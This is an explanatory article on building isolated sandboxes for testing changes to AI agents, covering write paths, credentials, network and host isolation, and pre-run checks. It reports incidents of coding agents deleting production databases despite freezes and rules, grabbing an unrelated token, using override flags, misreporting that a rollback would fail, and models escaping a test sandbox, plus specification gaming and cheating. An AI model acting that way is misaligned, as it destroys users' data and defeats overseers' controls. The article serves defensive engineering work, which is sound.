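# Sandboxes for testing changes to AI systems: isolation, outside services, records and fidelity

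## What a test sandbox for an AI system is, and what people disagree about

A test sandbox for an AI system is an isolated environment where engineers can run a changed version of the system on realistic work before it goes live. The system acts there much as it would in service: it looks up records, runs code and sends messages. None of this touches production, the live systems, data and services that real users depend on. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where programmers have long confined programs they do not trust to a space with limited access to the rest of the machine. (The "regulatory sandbox" of financial and AI law is a different thing, a scheme under which a regulator lets a firm try out a new product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed.)

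Sandboxes matter most for AI agents. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools for acting at its own discretion. An agent that goes wrong in a test can make a mistaken payment, whereas a tester can discard a chatbot's bad output. Testers have to let a changed agent act to find out what it does, so they need a place where its payments are not real.

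A retailer might have a customer-support agent that reads orders, issues refunds, sends email and queries a courier's tracking service. The retailer wants to replace the agent's model and its prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation.

### Kinds of change, and why someone has to run them

For testing purposes, a change is any modification to an AI system that could alter its behaviour. A new model is the obvious example, though it may no longer be the typical one. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that developers now improve agents less by changing the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) than by reworking the memory, skills and software around the model.

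| What changes | How behaviour can shift |
|---|---|
| Model | A new model can pick different tools, or use them in a different order, on the same instructions. |
| Prompt | One added line can affect tasks that the line never mentions. |
| Tools | A new tool makes a new kind of action possible, and a reworded description can alter when the model uses an old one. |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the system looks up, such as a refund policy, supply the facts it acts on. |
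| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions steer later ones. |
| Safeguards | A stricter filter can block honest customers, and a looser one can let abuse through. |
| Serving software | Caching, context handling and default settings determine what the model receives and how long it reasons. |

Reading a change and thinking it through can miss problems, as three real changes show. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, traces a run of complaints about its coding agent to a default setting, a piece of context-handling code and an instruction in the prompt. The setting lowered the amount of reasoning the model did by default. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which seemed a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. The code was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for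 over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had done what it did. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests all missed the bug.

The prompt instruction is the most informative of the three. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Its wording doesn't suggest that it would harm a coding agent, and weeks of internal testing found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

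Reading code can still catch bugs. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty code together with the surrounding repositories, a newer model found the bug, though the older one still missed it. Testing fell short too, since Anthropic had run tests before all three changes. The idle-session bug appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Running a change is informative only if the test tasks include the situations in which the change causes harm. It is therefore important to use a representative workload, a set of test tasks whose mix resembles what the system handles in production.

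Changes also interact. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once, so engineers added resets to the surrounding software. The next model, Opus 4.5, didn't do this, and the resets served no purpose. So the retailer has to test the new model and the new prompt together, because it can't work out their combined effect by testing each change separately and adding up the results.

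A sandbox also has to run the system more than once, because one clean run is weak evidence. Researchers at Princeton University, responding to NIST's notice, reported that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

### One test run, from request to refund

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 lamp never arrived and asks for a refund. A program called the harness starts the test, passes messages between the model and its tools, and collects the results. It first loads a copy of the orders database into the sandbox, with invented customers in place of real ones. It then sends the model the new prompt, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.

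The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup against the copy and returns a record of one lamp, priced at £40 and shipped twelve days ago, with a tracking number. The model then makes a tracking query, which is harder to handle because the courier is another company whose service lies outside the sandbox. Suppose a result comes back anyway, by whatever means, and shows that the courier has lost the parcel. The model requests a £40 refund, which adds a row to the sandbox's refund table but moves no money. It then writes an email, which goes to a test mailbox, and closes the conversation with a polite message.

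The harness can now score the run by checking the table for exactly one refund, of the right amount and against the right order, and the mailbox for a matching email. The polite message alone would be weak evidence, since a version that refunded the lamp twice could end with the same words. A version that skipped the courier and refunded at once would leave exactly the same row in the database, so only a record of the steps would show the difference.

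The harness sits between the model and the sandbox. The model, which often runs on its provider's servers, makes up the system under test together with its prompt and tools. The sandbox holds the copied database, the test mailbox and any code the agent runs. Outside services, in this case the courier, are beyond the sandbox. A recorder keeps the trace, an ordered and timed record of the steps. In Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the recorder is a log where software can add entries but not change earlier ones. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log as holding every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a run afterwards.

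### Why the harness stays outside

A harness could also run inside the sandbox, next to the files and code that the agent works on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, decided against this in Inspect, its open-source framework for such tests. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in when the model requests them. The main reason is security, since nothing should happen inside the sandbox unless Inspect has allowed and started it. AISI still expects that agents may in future try to attack Inspect's own code from within the sandbox.

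Anthropic's hosted service originally put the harness, log and sandbox in a single container, an isolated group of processes on a shared machine. Code written by the model therefore ran beside the credentials for other systems, and an attacker who could insert an instruction into text the agent read only had to get the model to inspect its own environment to reach them. Faults were also hard to trace, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where sandboxed code cannot reach them. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends the same split for similar reasons, and advises developers to design their systems assuming that someone will attempt such an attack. For the retailer, this means keeping any key to a payment system out of the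 sandbox.

Code that runs in the harness is outside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains that a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and that only the work it explicitly hands over runs in the container. Switching off the container's network therefore doesn't disconnect the harness. If the retailer's engineers wrote the tracking tool as an ordinary function, it could contact the real courier no matter how tightly they had closed the sandbox. A refund tool built the same way, with live credentials, could pay out real money.

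AISI classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling concerns which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host isolation concerns how well the set-up prevents the model from escaping into the machine underneath or compromising it. AISI's toolkit offers containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk tests.
- Network isolation concerns which external systems the model can reach, the internet included.

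A sandbox can be strict on one axis and lax on another. The support agent has a few narrow tools and cannot run its own code, so the host axis matters less for it than for a coding agent with a command line. The network axis is harder because of the courier. Engineers can also loosen network isolation by accident. Inspect's default configuration gives the container no network access, but a custom configuration replaces the default entirely. AISI warns that Docker Compose, the underlying container software, then allows outbound internet access unless the new file forbids it.

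### What the sandbox guards against

How much isolation is enough depends on what might go wrong inside the sandbox. The most obvious danger is an ordinary mistake, such as an agent misreading an order number and refunding a stranger, or repeating a refund after a slow reply. In August 2025, AISI said accidental damage to infrastructure was its main concern in agent testing. The Princeton University researchers treat such mistakes as a security matter, because an agent that behaves differently each time it runs can be a threat even if it isn't pursuing the wrong goal.

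Hostile content is another danger. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent will read, causing it to take harmful actions. A support agent reads messages from strangers, and the retailer might well test it on copies of real messages to keep the test realistic. The test would then include any attacks those messages contain.

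A capable system may also reach its goal by a shortcut. NIST's list of agent risks includes "specification gaming", in which a model that nobody has tampered with satisfies the letter of a goal but misses its purpose. If the retailer's score counts conversations that end without a complaint, an agent could score well by refunding everyone. An agent with wider access might instead find the file of expected answers, or edit the table that the harness is about to check. AISI already tests whether agents can escape sandboxes, and it is researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted.

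A tester who worries only about accidents can use a weaker sandbox than one who expects an attacker or a very capable model to search for a way out. Such a search may find, on the first day, a gap that accidents would hit only once in many thousands of runs.

### An old rule, and four ways to follow it

The requirement to test changes in a separate environment is older than AI agents. Control CM-4(1) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before implementing them in the operational one, and to look for harm from "flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice". NIST published the current revision in September 2020 and did not change this control in a minor release in August 2025. Open Security Architecture,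 a site that maps the catalogue, places the control in the "high" baseline, the set for systems whose failure would do the most harm. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an adaptation to AI, including agents, is still in development ("super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI).

Under CM-4(1), activity in the test environment must not affect operations, and operational information must not pass inadvertently into the test environment. The separation can be physical or logical, but an organisation that chooses logical separation has to decide how strong the mechanism must be. Under a related control, CM-2(6), the test configuration should mirror the operational one as far as practicable, so that results are representative. The retailer can meet both requirements for its orders database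 by copying it carefully. But they conflict for the courier's tracking service, because the most faithful version is the real service, which is outside the test environment.

There are four views on what to do about it. Some people would seal the sandbox, so that no traffic leaves it and the agent works only with what the testers have put inside. Others would allow controlled access through a gateway, a service outside the sandbox that checks each request against a list of permitted destinations and operations, forwards it and logs it. A third group would simulate the courier with a stand-in that returns its own tracking replies. A fourth group thinks the test has to finish on live traffic. The changed agent would first run in a shadow test, where it handles copies of live requests and the retailer keeps its outputs and actions from reaching customers or live systems. It would then go into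 a canary release, where it serves a small share of real customers and software withdraws it automatically if the measures worsen.

Four questions divide these views:

- Does one permitted connection, such as the tracking query, defeat the isolation?
- How much of a test run does the recorder have to keep, from the final answer down to every intermediate state of the context, files and database?
- Can anyone trust that record, and can engineers repeat the run from it?
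- How far does a result in the sandbox carry over to production, where the services, the customers and perhaps the model's own behaviour are different?

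## The agreed minimum: no way to write to production

All four views share the rule that nothing the agent does in the sandbox may change production. A refund in a test should never pay anyone, and a deletion should never remove a live record. The rule holds until a canary release, which lifts it on purpose because the agent then serves real customers.

Under this rule, any attempt by the model to write to production has to fail, even when someone has got a setting wrong. A prompt that forbids writing to live systems doesn't ensure this, and neither does a setting that points the agent's tools at a test database. A team that relies on either can break the rule without realizing it.

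### Why an instruction or a setting isn't enough

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin, who recovered the data by hand, that a rollback would not work. Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

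The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent's connection to the live database still accepted writes. Replit responded by separating development and production databases automatically.

An instruction works only if the model follows it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that many agents keep their safety guidance in text files, and that later text in the model's context can override it. In all four agents they tested, the checks on file access also ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so the checks had no protection of their own. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, assumes that any method based on prompts can fail. The alternative is barriers that no prompt can remove, such as virtual machines and filtered network traffic.

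A setting doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but one wrong value can undo it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a case from 28 July 2026 in which a coding agent was repairing the database for a developer's personal project. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma need a disposable "shadow" database, which they wipe at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer, whose own post is the main source for the case, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

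The wrong address did so much damage because the developer had also given the agent production access. If the agent had only had a login that worked solely on a test database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

Warnings are not a substitute for blocking write access to production. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that when older tools refuse a destructive command, the error message includes the flag that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task uses the flag. In one such case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables, because a configuration file pointed at production and the tool did not check. Will Madden leads engineering on Prisma's open-source software and has a new version to promote, but anyone can read the error messages the explanation relies on.

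### The support agent's write paths

A write path is any direct or indirect route by which something in the sandbox could alter production. The support agent has at least eight.

| Write path | How a test could alter production | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders database | A tool connects with the live address and a live login. | Give the tool a copy, and a login that the live database rejects. |
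| Refund API (the payment system's interface for programs) | A request with a live key pays out money. | Record refunds in a test table, and keep live keys out of the sandbox and the harness. |
| Email | A test message reaches a customer. | Send all mail to a test mailbox and block every other mail server. |
| Message queues | The agent posts "refund approved", and a live program acts on it. | Run a separate queue that no live program reads. |
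| Shared caches | A test record replaces the stored copy that live customers see. | Run a separate cache. Different names inside a shared cache are only a setting. |
| Deployment pipeline | A change to the code or prompt triggers an automatic release. | Let the test identity read the code, but not alter the release version or start a release. |
| Log and metric stores | Test errors set off alarms or distort the figures for live service. | Send test logs and metrics to their own store. |
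| Files that a trusted program later runs | A script or settings file left in a shared folder runs with someone else's permissions. | Share no writable folders, and treat everything that leaves the sandbox as data. |

Engineers tend to think of the database, the refund API and email first, because the agent's tools write to them directly. The other routes are easier to miss. A sandbox can leave a message in a queue, and a live program authorized to issue refunds will then issue one, even though the sandbox never contacts the payment system. Writing to log and metric stores can also do harm if another program acts on their contents. If the retailer's canary software withdraws a release when errors rise, a burst of errors from a test could make it withdraw a healthy release.

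A deployment pipeline can carry changes from a test environment to production by design. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. It flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The agent's changes can therefore still reach production, and safety depends on how carefully the user reads before approving them.

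### Separate accounts and credentials

Running the sandbox in its own cloud account closes several of the paths in the table at once. An identity in the test account has no permissions in the production account unless someone grants them, so engineers don't have to forbid each operation separately.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live platform because this separation was missing. He published a timeline under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the existing infrastructure, which ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps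 $5 to $10 a month.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found an empty list and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old Terraform folder across for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with one that listed the live platform. It then ran the command that destroys everything on the list. This deleted the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table, along with the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev's console didn't show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

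Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The mistake could destroy the platform only because the same permissions covered both projects. Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and is considering separate cloud accounts for development and production. Separate accounts are the stronger measure because they don't depend on a tired person reading a long plan correctly.

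The credentials inside the sandbox should be short-lived and valid only in the test environment. In practice, the harness requests them at the start of a run from an identity service that production doesn't trust, and they expire soon after the run is due to end. Expiry limits what anyone can do with a credential that leaks into a log, but it doesn't protect production during the run, when a valid production credential could be used to do damage within seconds.

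On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal version of production, when it hit a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too. The project's rules had forbidden destructive commands. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything.

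Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the token had access to everything in the customer's account. They disagree about whose failure that was. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had a separate staging environment but did not separate its credentials. The agent's written "confession" drew much of the press attention, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any behaviour.

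Crane first restored a backup that was three months old and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. Previously, only deletions through its website had this delay.

The retailer should therefore build the sandbox from a clean disk image, never from an engineer's laptop, where old tokens remain in forgotten files. It should also check for credentials in environment variables and saved logins, and for access to the metadata service on many cloud machines, which gives credentials to any program on the machine that requests them.

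### No network route to production

The retailer can put the sandbox on its own network, with no connection to the live network and a firewall that blocks traffic between them. A production credential that leaks into the sandbox is then useless there, because the sandbox cannot reach production. If either the network or the credentials are set up incorrectly, the other still protects production.

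At a minimum, the firewall has to block both the retailer's own network and the addresses through which people manage production. The PocketOS agent called Railway's public API over the internet without ever entering a private network, and any sandbox with open internet access has the same kind of route to its owner's cloud provider. The four views differ on how much other outside traffic to permit, if any.

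The restriction must also cover the harness, since a tool's own code often runs there. The harness needs access to the model's provider and the sandbox, but not to the live orders database. Preventing code in the sandbox from breaking into the host machine is a separate problem.

### Database copies and branches

The agent still needs somewhere to record its refunds. A full copy of the orders database would work, but copying a large database takes time and disk space, and each run needs a fresh copy. Otherwise, the agent would find the lamp already refunded on the second run.

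Copy-on-write solves this by storing only the differences. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes how this works for files. The original is a read-only base layer, all writes go to an upper layer, and the program sees the two merged. In the lamp test, the refund would go into the upper layer, and the order in the base layer would still have no refund. Deleting the upper layer resets the test.

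Databases can work in the same way. Neon, which sells hosted databases, says that when it makes a branch for Replit, its storage engine points the branch at the state of the database at a chosen moment, without copying all the data. A separate server handles the branch's queries, so reads and writes on the branch stay out of production. fn2 gives every preview of a code change its own disposable database in about 300 milliseconds, and nine running at once took up 454 MB of disk. At that speed and size, the retailer can create a new branch for every run.

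A branch keeps its data separate from its parent's, but one management login may be able to delete both. Such a login has to stay out of the sandbox. The PocketOS backups had a similar weakness, because one command deleted them along with the original.

A copy may also contain routes back to the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case from September 2026 in which a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned out the old copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

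The orders database could hold equivalents of those junctions: links to other databases, stored keys, and web addresses that it notifies when an order changes. A table of queued emails is worse, because the mail program will send them if someone starts it in the sandbox. Engineers have to clear all of these from the copy before testing.

### Why a read-only account is weaker than a copy

Some teams will want to skip the copying and let the agent read the live database through an account that cannot write. The data is then perfectly current, and the account looks safe. It still has several weaknesses:

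- **Load.** The agent's queries compete with those of real customers. A new model that repeats the same lookup fifty times slows the shop down without writing anything.
- **Locks.** In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, even a read takes a light lock on the table and holds it until the transaction ends. If a test hangs in mid-transaction and an engineer then tries to add a column, the engineer's command has to wait, and later customer queries queue behind it.
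- **Functions with side effects.** PostgreSQL also lets a function run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. An account with no right to change a table can therefore change it by calling such a function, and by default every account may call a newly created one.
- **Exposure.** Real names and addresses enter the model's context, the trace and the model provider's servers. A hostile message could then lead the agent to pass one customer's details to another.

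Replit avoids part of this by letting its agent read production through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. A replica takes most of the load off the live database and rejects writes, including those inside functions, but the exposure remains. That may be acceptable for an agent diagnosing a fault in a live app, but it doesn't suit a test of the support agent. The agent couldn't record a refund, so the test wouldn't show whether the new version pays twice.

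### Masking personal data

A copy has the exposure problem too, because a branch of the live database contains every customer's records. The retailer should mask a copy by replacing personal details with invented ones. It should do this outside the sandbox, so that the real details never enter it, then check the result and make all test branches from the masked version.

The replacements have to be consistent. If the orders table changes Maria Lopez to Anna Berg, the customer's message and the delivery record need to show Anna Berg too. Otherwise the agent's lookup will fail and testers will blame the new model. Prices, order dates and parcel status should stay the same, since the refund policy depends on them. It also helps to preserve oddities such as apostrophes and very long surnames, because tidy invented names would hide faults that appear only with them.

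Free text is much harder to mask than database columns. A customer may write that the lamp was for a daughter's birthday and should have gone to the neighbour at number 14. Software can find the names and addresses that also appear in the customer's record, and a language model can catch many of the rest, but some will remain. Masked messages are therefore less sensitive than the originals but still not harmless, so the retailer should limit who sees them and how long it keeps them.

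Masking can also provide a second barrier on the email path. Internet standards reserve certain domains, such as example.com, for documentation and testing. If every masked address ends in one of them, a message that gets past the test mailbox won't reach a customer.

### A one-way path for results

The test is useful only if the retailer can get results out of the sandbox, such as scores, traces and perhaps an improved prompt. The safest way is to have a program outside the sandbox collect them. The sandbox writes to its own folder, and the collector, which runs under a separate identity, reads from that folder. This way, the sandbox doesn't need credentials for any outside system, as it would if it delivered the results itself.

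The collector should accept only the formats it expects and never run what it receives. This rules out some convenient file types, such as Python's "pickle" format, which can run code when a program loads the file. Build scripts and spreadsheets with macros carry the same risk, and a log can contain text that misleads an AI system asked to summarise it.

Some tools can hold back an agent's changes until someone has reviewed them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for Linux programs that captures file writes in a separate layer. When the program ends, its operator can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A test should never merge its changes automatically. If the retailer wants to use a prompt produced in the sandbox, a person should read it and submit it through the normal release process.

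The test database should not be merged back into production. Neon notes that databases, unlike code, don't consist of text files and so don't merge cleanly. By the time a test ends, the live database has new orders and the test copy has fake refunds. If the test included a change to the database's structure, engineers can run the instructions for that change again on the live database. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would duplicate the production database, apply such a change to the isolated duplicate, and report whether it worked.

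### A check before each run

All of these controls can decay. An engineer adds a permission to fix an urgent fault, or a new tool arrives with its own login. Before each run, then, the harness should attempt a harmless write along every path in the table and refuse to start unless every attempt fails. The check works as follows:

1. Run each attempt from inside the sandbox and again from the harness, using whatever credentials are present there.
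2. Give each attempt a marker unique to the run. It could be a row for a table that exists only for this purpose, an email to an engineer, a cache entry that expires in a minute, or a small script that would leave a trace if anything ran it.
3. Require the failure to come at the connection or the login. Suppose the harness requests a refund for an order that doesn't exist. If the refund API replies that it cannot find the order, the request got through, and a real order number would have paid out.
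4. Repeat each attempt against the sandbox's own database, mailbox and queue, where it has to succeed. A broken attempt would otherwise look like a closed path.
5. Search production for the markers, since a queue or a scheduled job may deliver a write some time later.

A test write from the sandbox would also fail if the production address were mistyped, so a failure alone doesn't show that the sandbox is isolated. From time to time, an engineer with real permissions should send the same writes from outside the sandbox and confirm that they arrive.

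The check has to test what the credentials permit as well as where the tools currently point. At 10 p.m. on the day of the DataTalks.Club deletion, Terraform's list was empty, so inspecting it would have revealed no live systems. A trial write with the agent's credentials would have succeeded, which would have been reason enough to stop.

PocketOS is a harder case, because a check of known paths might well have missed a token that its owner believed was only for web domains. The harness should also search the sandbox's files and environment variables for anything that looks like a credential, and check with the issuing service what each credential permits. If the service can't provide this information, the harness should remove the credential before the run starts, and an engineer should revoke it.

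## The case for a sealed sandbox

A check before each run covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. A sealed sandbox has no connection to the outside, so nobody needs a complete list of routes. The support agent's query would not reach the courier. The strictest version is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link joins the test machines to any outside network.

Security researchers called for this kind of strictness in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence for a unit of the security company Sophos, says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such a test should run in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Gold, in *What went wrong*, reported for CNN that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's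 Center for Security and Emerging Technology also wants stricter sandboxes, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre and plug in on site. Ji would add a manual switch to cut off a model's network access during risky tests.

They start from the fact that every service the sandbox can reach is more software, and any software may have flaws. Ji pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software behind the one permitted connection had known about the flaw that let the models out. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that once a model has tools, credentials and a place to run code, all of these become part of the security boundary. If the retailer permits tracking queries, its boundary grows to include the gateway, the code that reads each request, the system that looks up internet addresses and the courier's own servers. The retailer can inspect only some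 of these.

Unlike ordinary software under test, an agent also looks for ways around obstacles. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes how an agent whose first approach fails can plan again, try another tool or write a new one within a single run. Testers usually tell it what to achieve but leave the method open, so it has good reason to keep looking for one that works. Gold notes that every frontier model in a recent round of AISI tests tried to cheat at least sometimes.

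Sealing is also easy to check. Lu observes that engineers can use a network rule to block the public internet without understanding how the agent plans its work. An engineer can confirm in a few minutes that a machine has no connection, but confirming that a permitted connection is harmless would require knowing everything the service at the other end can do.

Not everyone draws Pilling's conclusion from the July incident. Colin Shea-Blymyer, also at the Georgetown centre, told IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". If carelessness was the cause, a better-built connection might have been enough to prevent the incident. Supporters of sealing can answer that engineers will be careless again, and that a sandbox with no network cable depends less on their care than one with a well-configured gateway.

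### Levels of host isolation

A sandbox without a network connection may run on a host machine that has one, and code that breaks out of the sandbox can use that connection. How hard it is to break out depends mainly on whether the sandbox has its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to request access to these from the kernel.

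The lightest approach runs the agent's code as an ordinary process with restrictions. Linux can limit which files and network ports a process may use, and it can refuse chosen system calls. Sandlock, a tool by Wang and Zheng, combines these features. It added only about 5 milliseconds to start-up, and the database program Redis ran as fast in it as without a sandbox. But the process still shares the host's entire kernel, so a flaw in any permitted system call could give the agent's code control of the machine. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

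Containers add a private view of files, processes and the network, but they still share the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that run code for AI agents in *AI Code Sandboxes*. The container-based product had the same kernel version as the host, so it was exposed to any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Over 24 months, they counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel, only some of which a sandboxed program could reach. They also found four in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, and all four allowed some kind of escape. Containers were also slower in Wang and Zheng's tests. Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start a small command, and Redis ran at about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker.

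gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host's. This second kernel runs in user space, meaning as an ordinary program, and handles most system calls itself. In the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, a filter limited it to 84 kinds of system call to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in what remains within reach. The same 24 months brought three published gVisor flaws. Two leaked information about the host, and none was an escape.

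How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports a web-server test that took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. The paper promotes Edera, a rival product, but a slowdown is consistent with gVisor's design. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads.

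A microVM has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware, which the processor helps keep separate from the host. Firecracker is one program that runs microVMs, and Kata Containers uses them to run ordinary containers. A flaw in the sandbox's kernel now exposes only that sandbox. The sandbox and the host still share the physical hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine, including KVM, which is part of the host's Linux kernel. A flaw in that software can expose the host and every other sandbox on it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted two such flaws in Firecracker, both published in 2026 without a demonstrated takeover of the host.

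Full virtual machines, such as those run with QEMU, have the same isolation boundary. They offer a wider range of virtual devices and can run almost any operating system, which helps if production runs on Windows. The extra device code gives an attacker more places to look for flaws, and booting a complete operating system usually takes many seconds.

Separate hardware removes the shared kernel, memory and virtual-machine software. Someone who takes over the test computer gets only that computer and whatever people connect to it. The drawbacks are mainly expense and setup time, since preparing a physical machine takes far longer than starting a virtual one. According to *Goldilocks Isolation*, renting a whole physical server from Amazon started at more than $4 an hour, against less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine. The physical server is much larger, so these prices overstate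 the premium for equal computing power. A team may need a physical server even to run microVMs, because many rented virtual machines cannot run other virtual machines inside them.

A well-designed sandbox can still be unsafe if its software is out of date. Two of the five products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison used, by default, virtual-machine software that nobody had updated for over a year and that lacked available fixes for serious published flaws. The number of published flaws is also a poor way to rank designs. One microVM program had none, most likely because few people had looked for them, and its own developers ran no automated search.

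### How much time isolation takes

Start-up figures for the same technology vary widely because testers time different things. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a new system for running many small virtual machines, reports the time from a request until a small web program replies. *Goldilocks Isolation* reports the time a container takes to start completely, with its files already on the machine.

| Isolation | *Nanvix*: request to first reply | *Goldilocks Isolation*: full container start |
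|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | not tested |
| Docker container | not tested | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | not tested | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | 2.4 s |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | not tested |

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. Restoring one cuts Firecracker's startup time by more than 90% because it skips most of the boot process.

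These delays are small compared with the time the model takes. *Airlock* (2026) reports that model calls took over 70% of the time from task to answer in tests with the agent OpenClaw. *Caging the Agents* puts a single model response at 0.5 to 3 seconds. The lamp refund needs about five responses, or 2.5 to 15 seconds. Booting Firecracker from scratch would add about a second, and restoring a snapshot would add less than a tenth of a second.

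People seem to mind the work of setting up a sandbox more than its slow speed. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, reports a survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 of whom were running their agents in an isolated environment. Among the 33 who were using one or had used one before, eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set everything up from scratch, and four complained about speed. The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so isolation is probably less common among coding-agent users in general.

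A container would probably be enough for the support agent, but a microVM costs so little per run that the retailer has little reason not to use one, especially if it expects to test less restricted agents later.

### A new machine for every run

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so shutting down the agent triggers the task. Saved instructions, scheduled jobs and altered settings can also affect whatever runs next. The simplest remedy is to use each machine once and then delete it. *Nanvix* deletes its machines after every run because new ones start fast enough that keeping old ones has no advantage. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine.

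Leftover processes can distort a score as well as a later run. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology. A process that an agent had left running could have kept improving its tool after time was up, so the evaluators stopped all the agent's processes before scoring. They also compared digital fingerprints of the submitted files from before and after, and rejected any that had changed.

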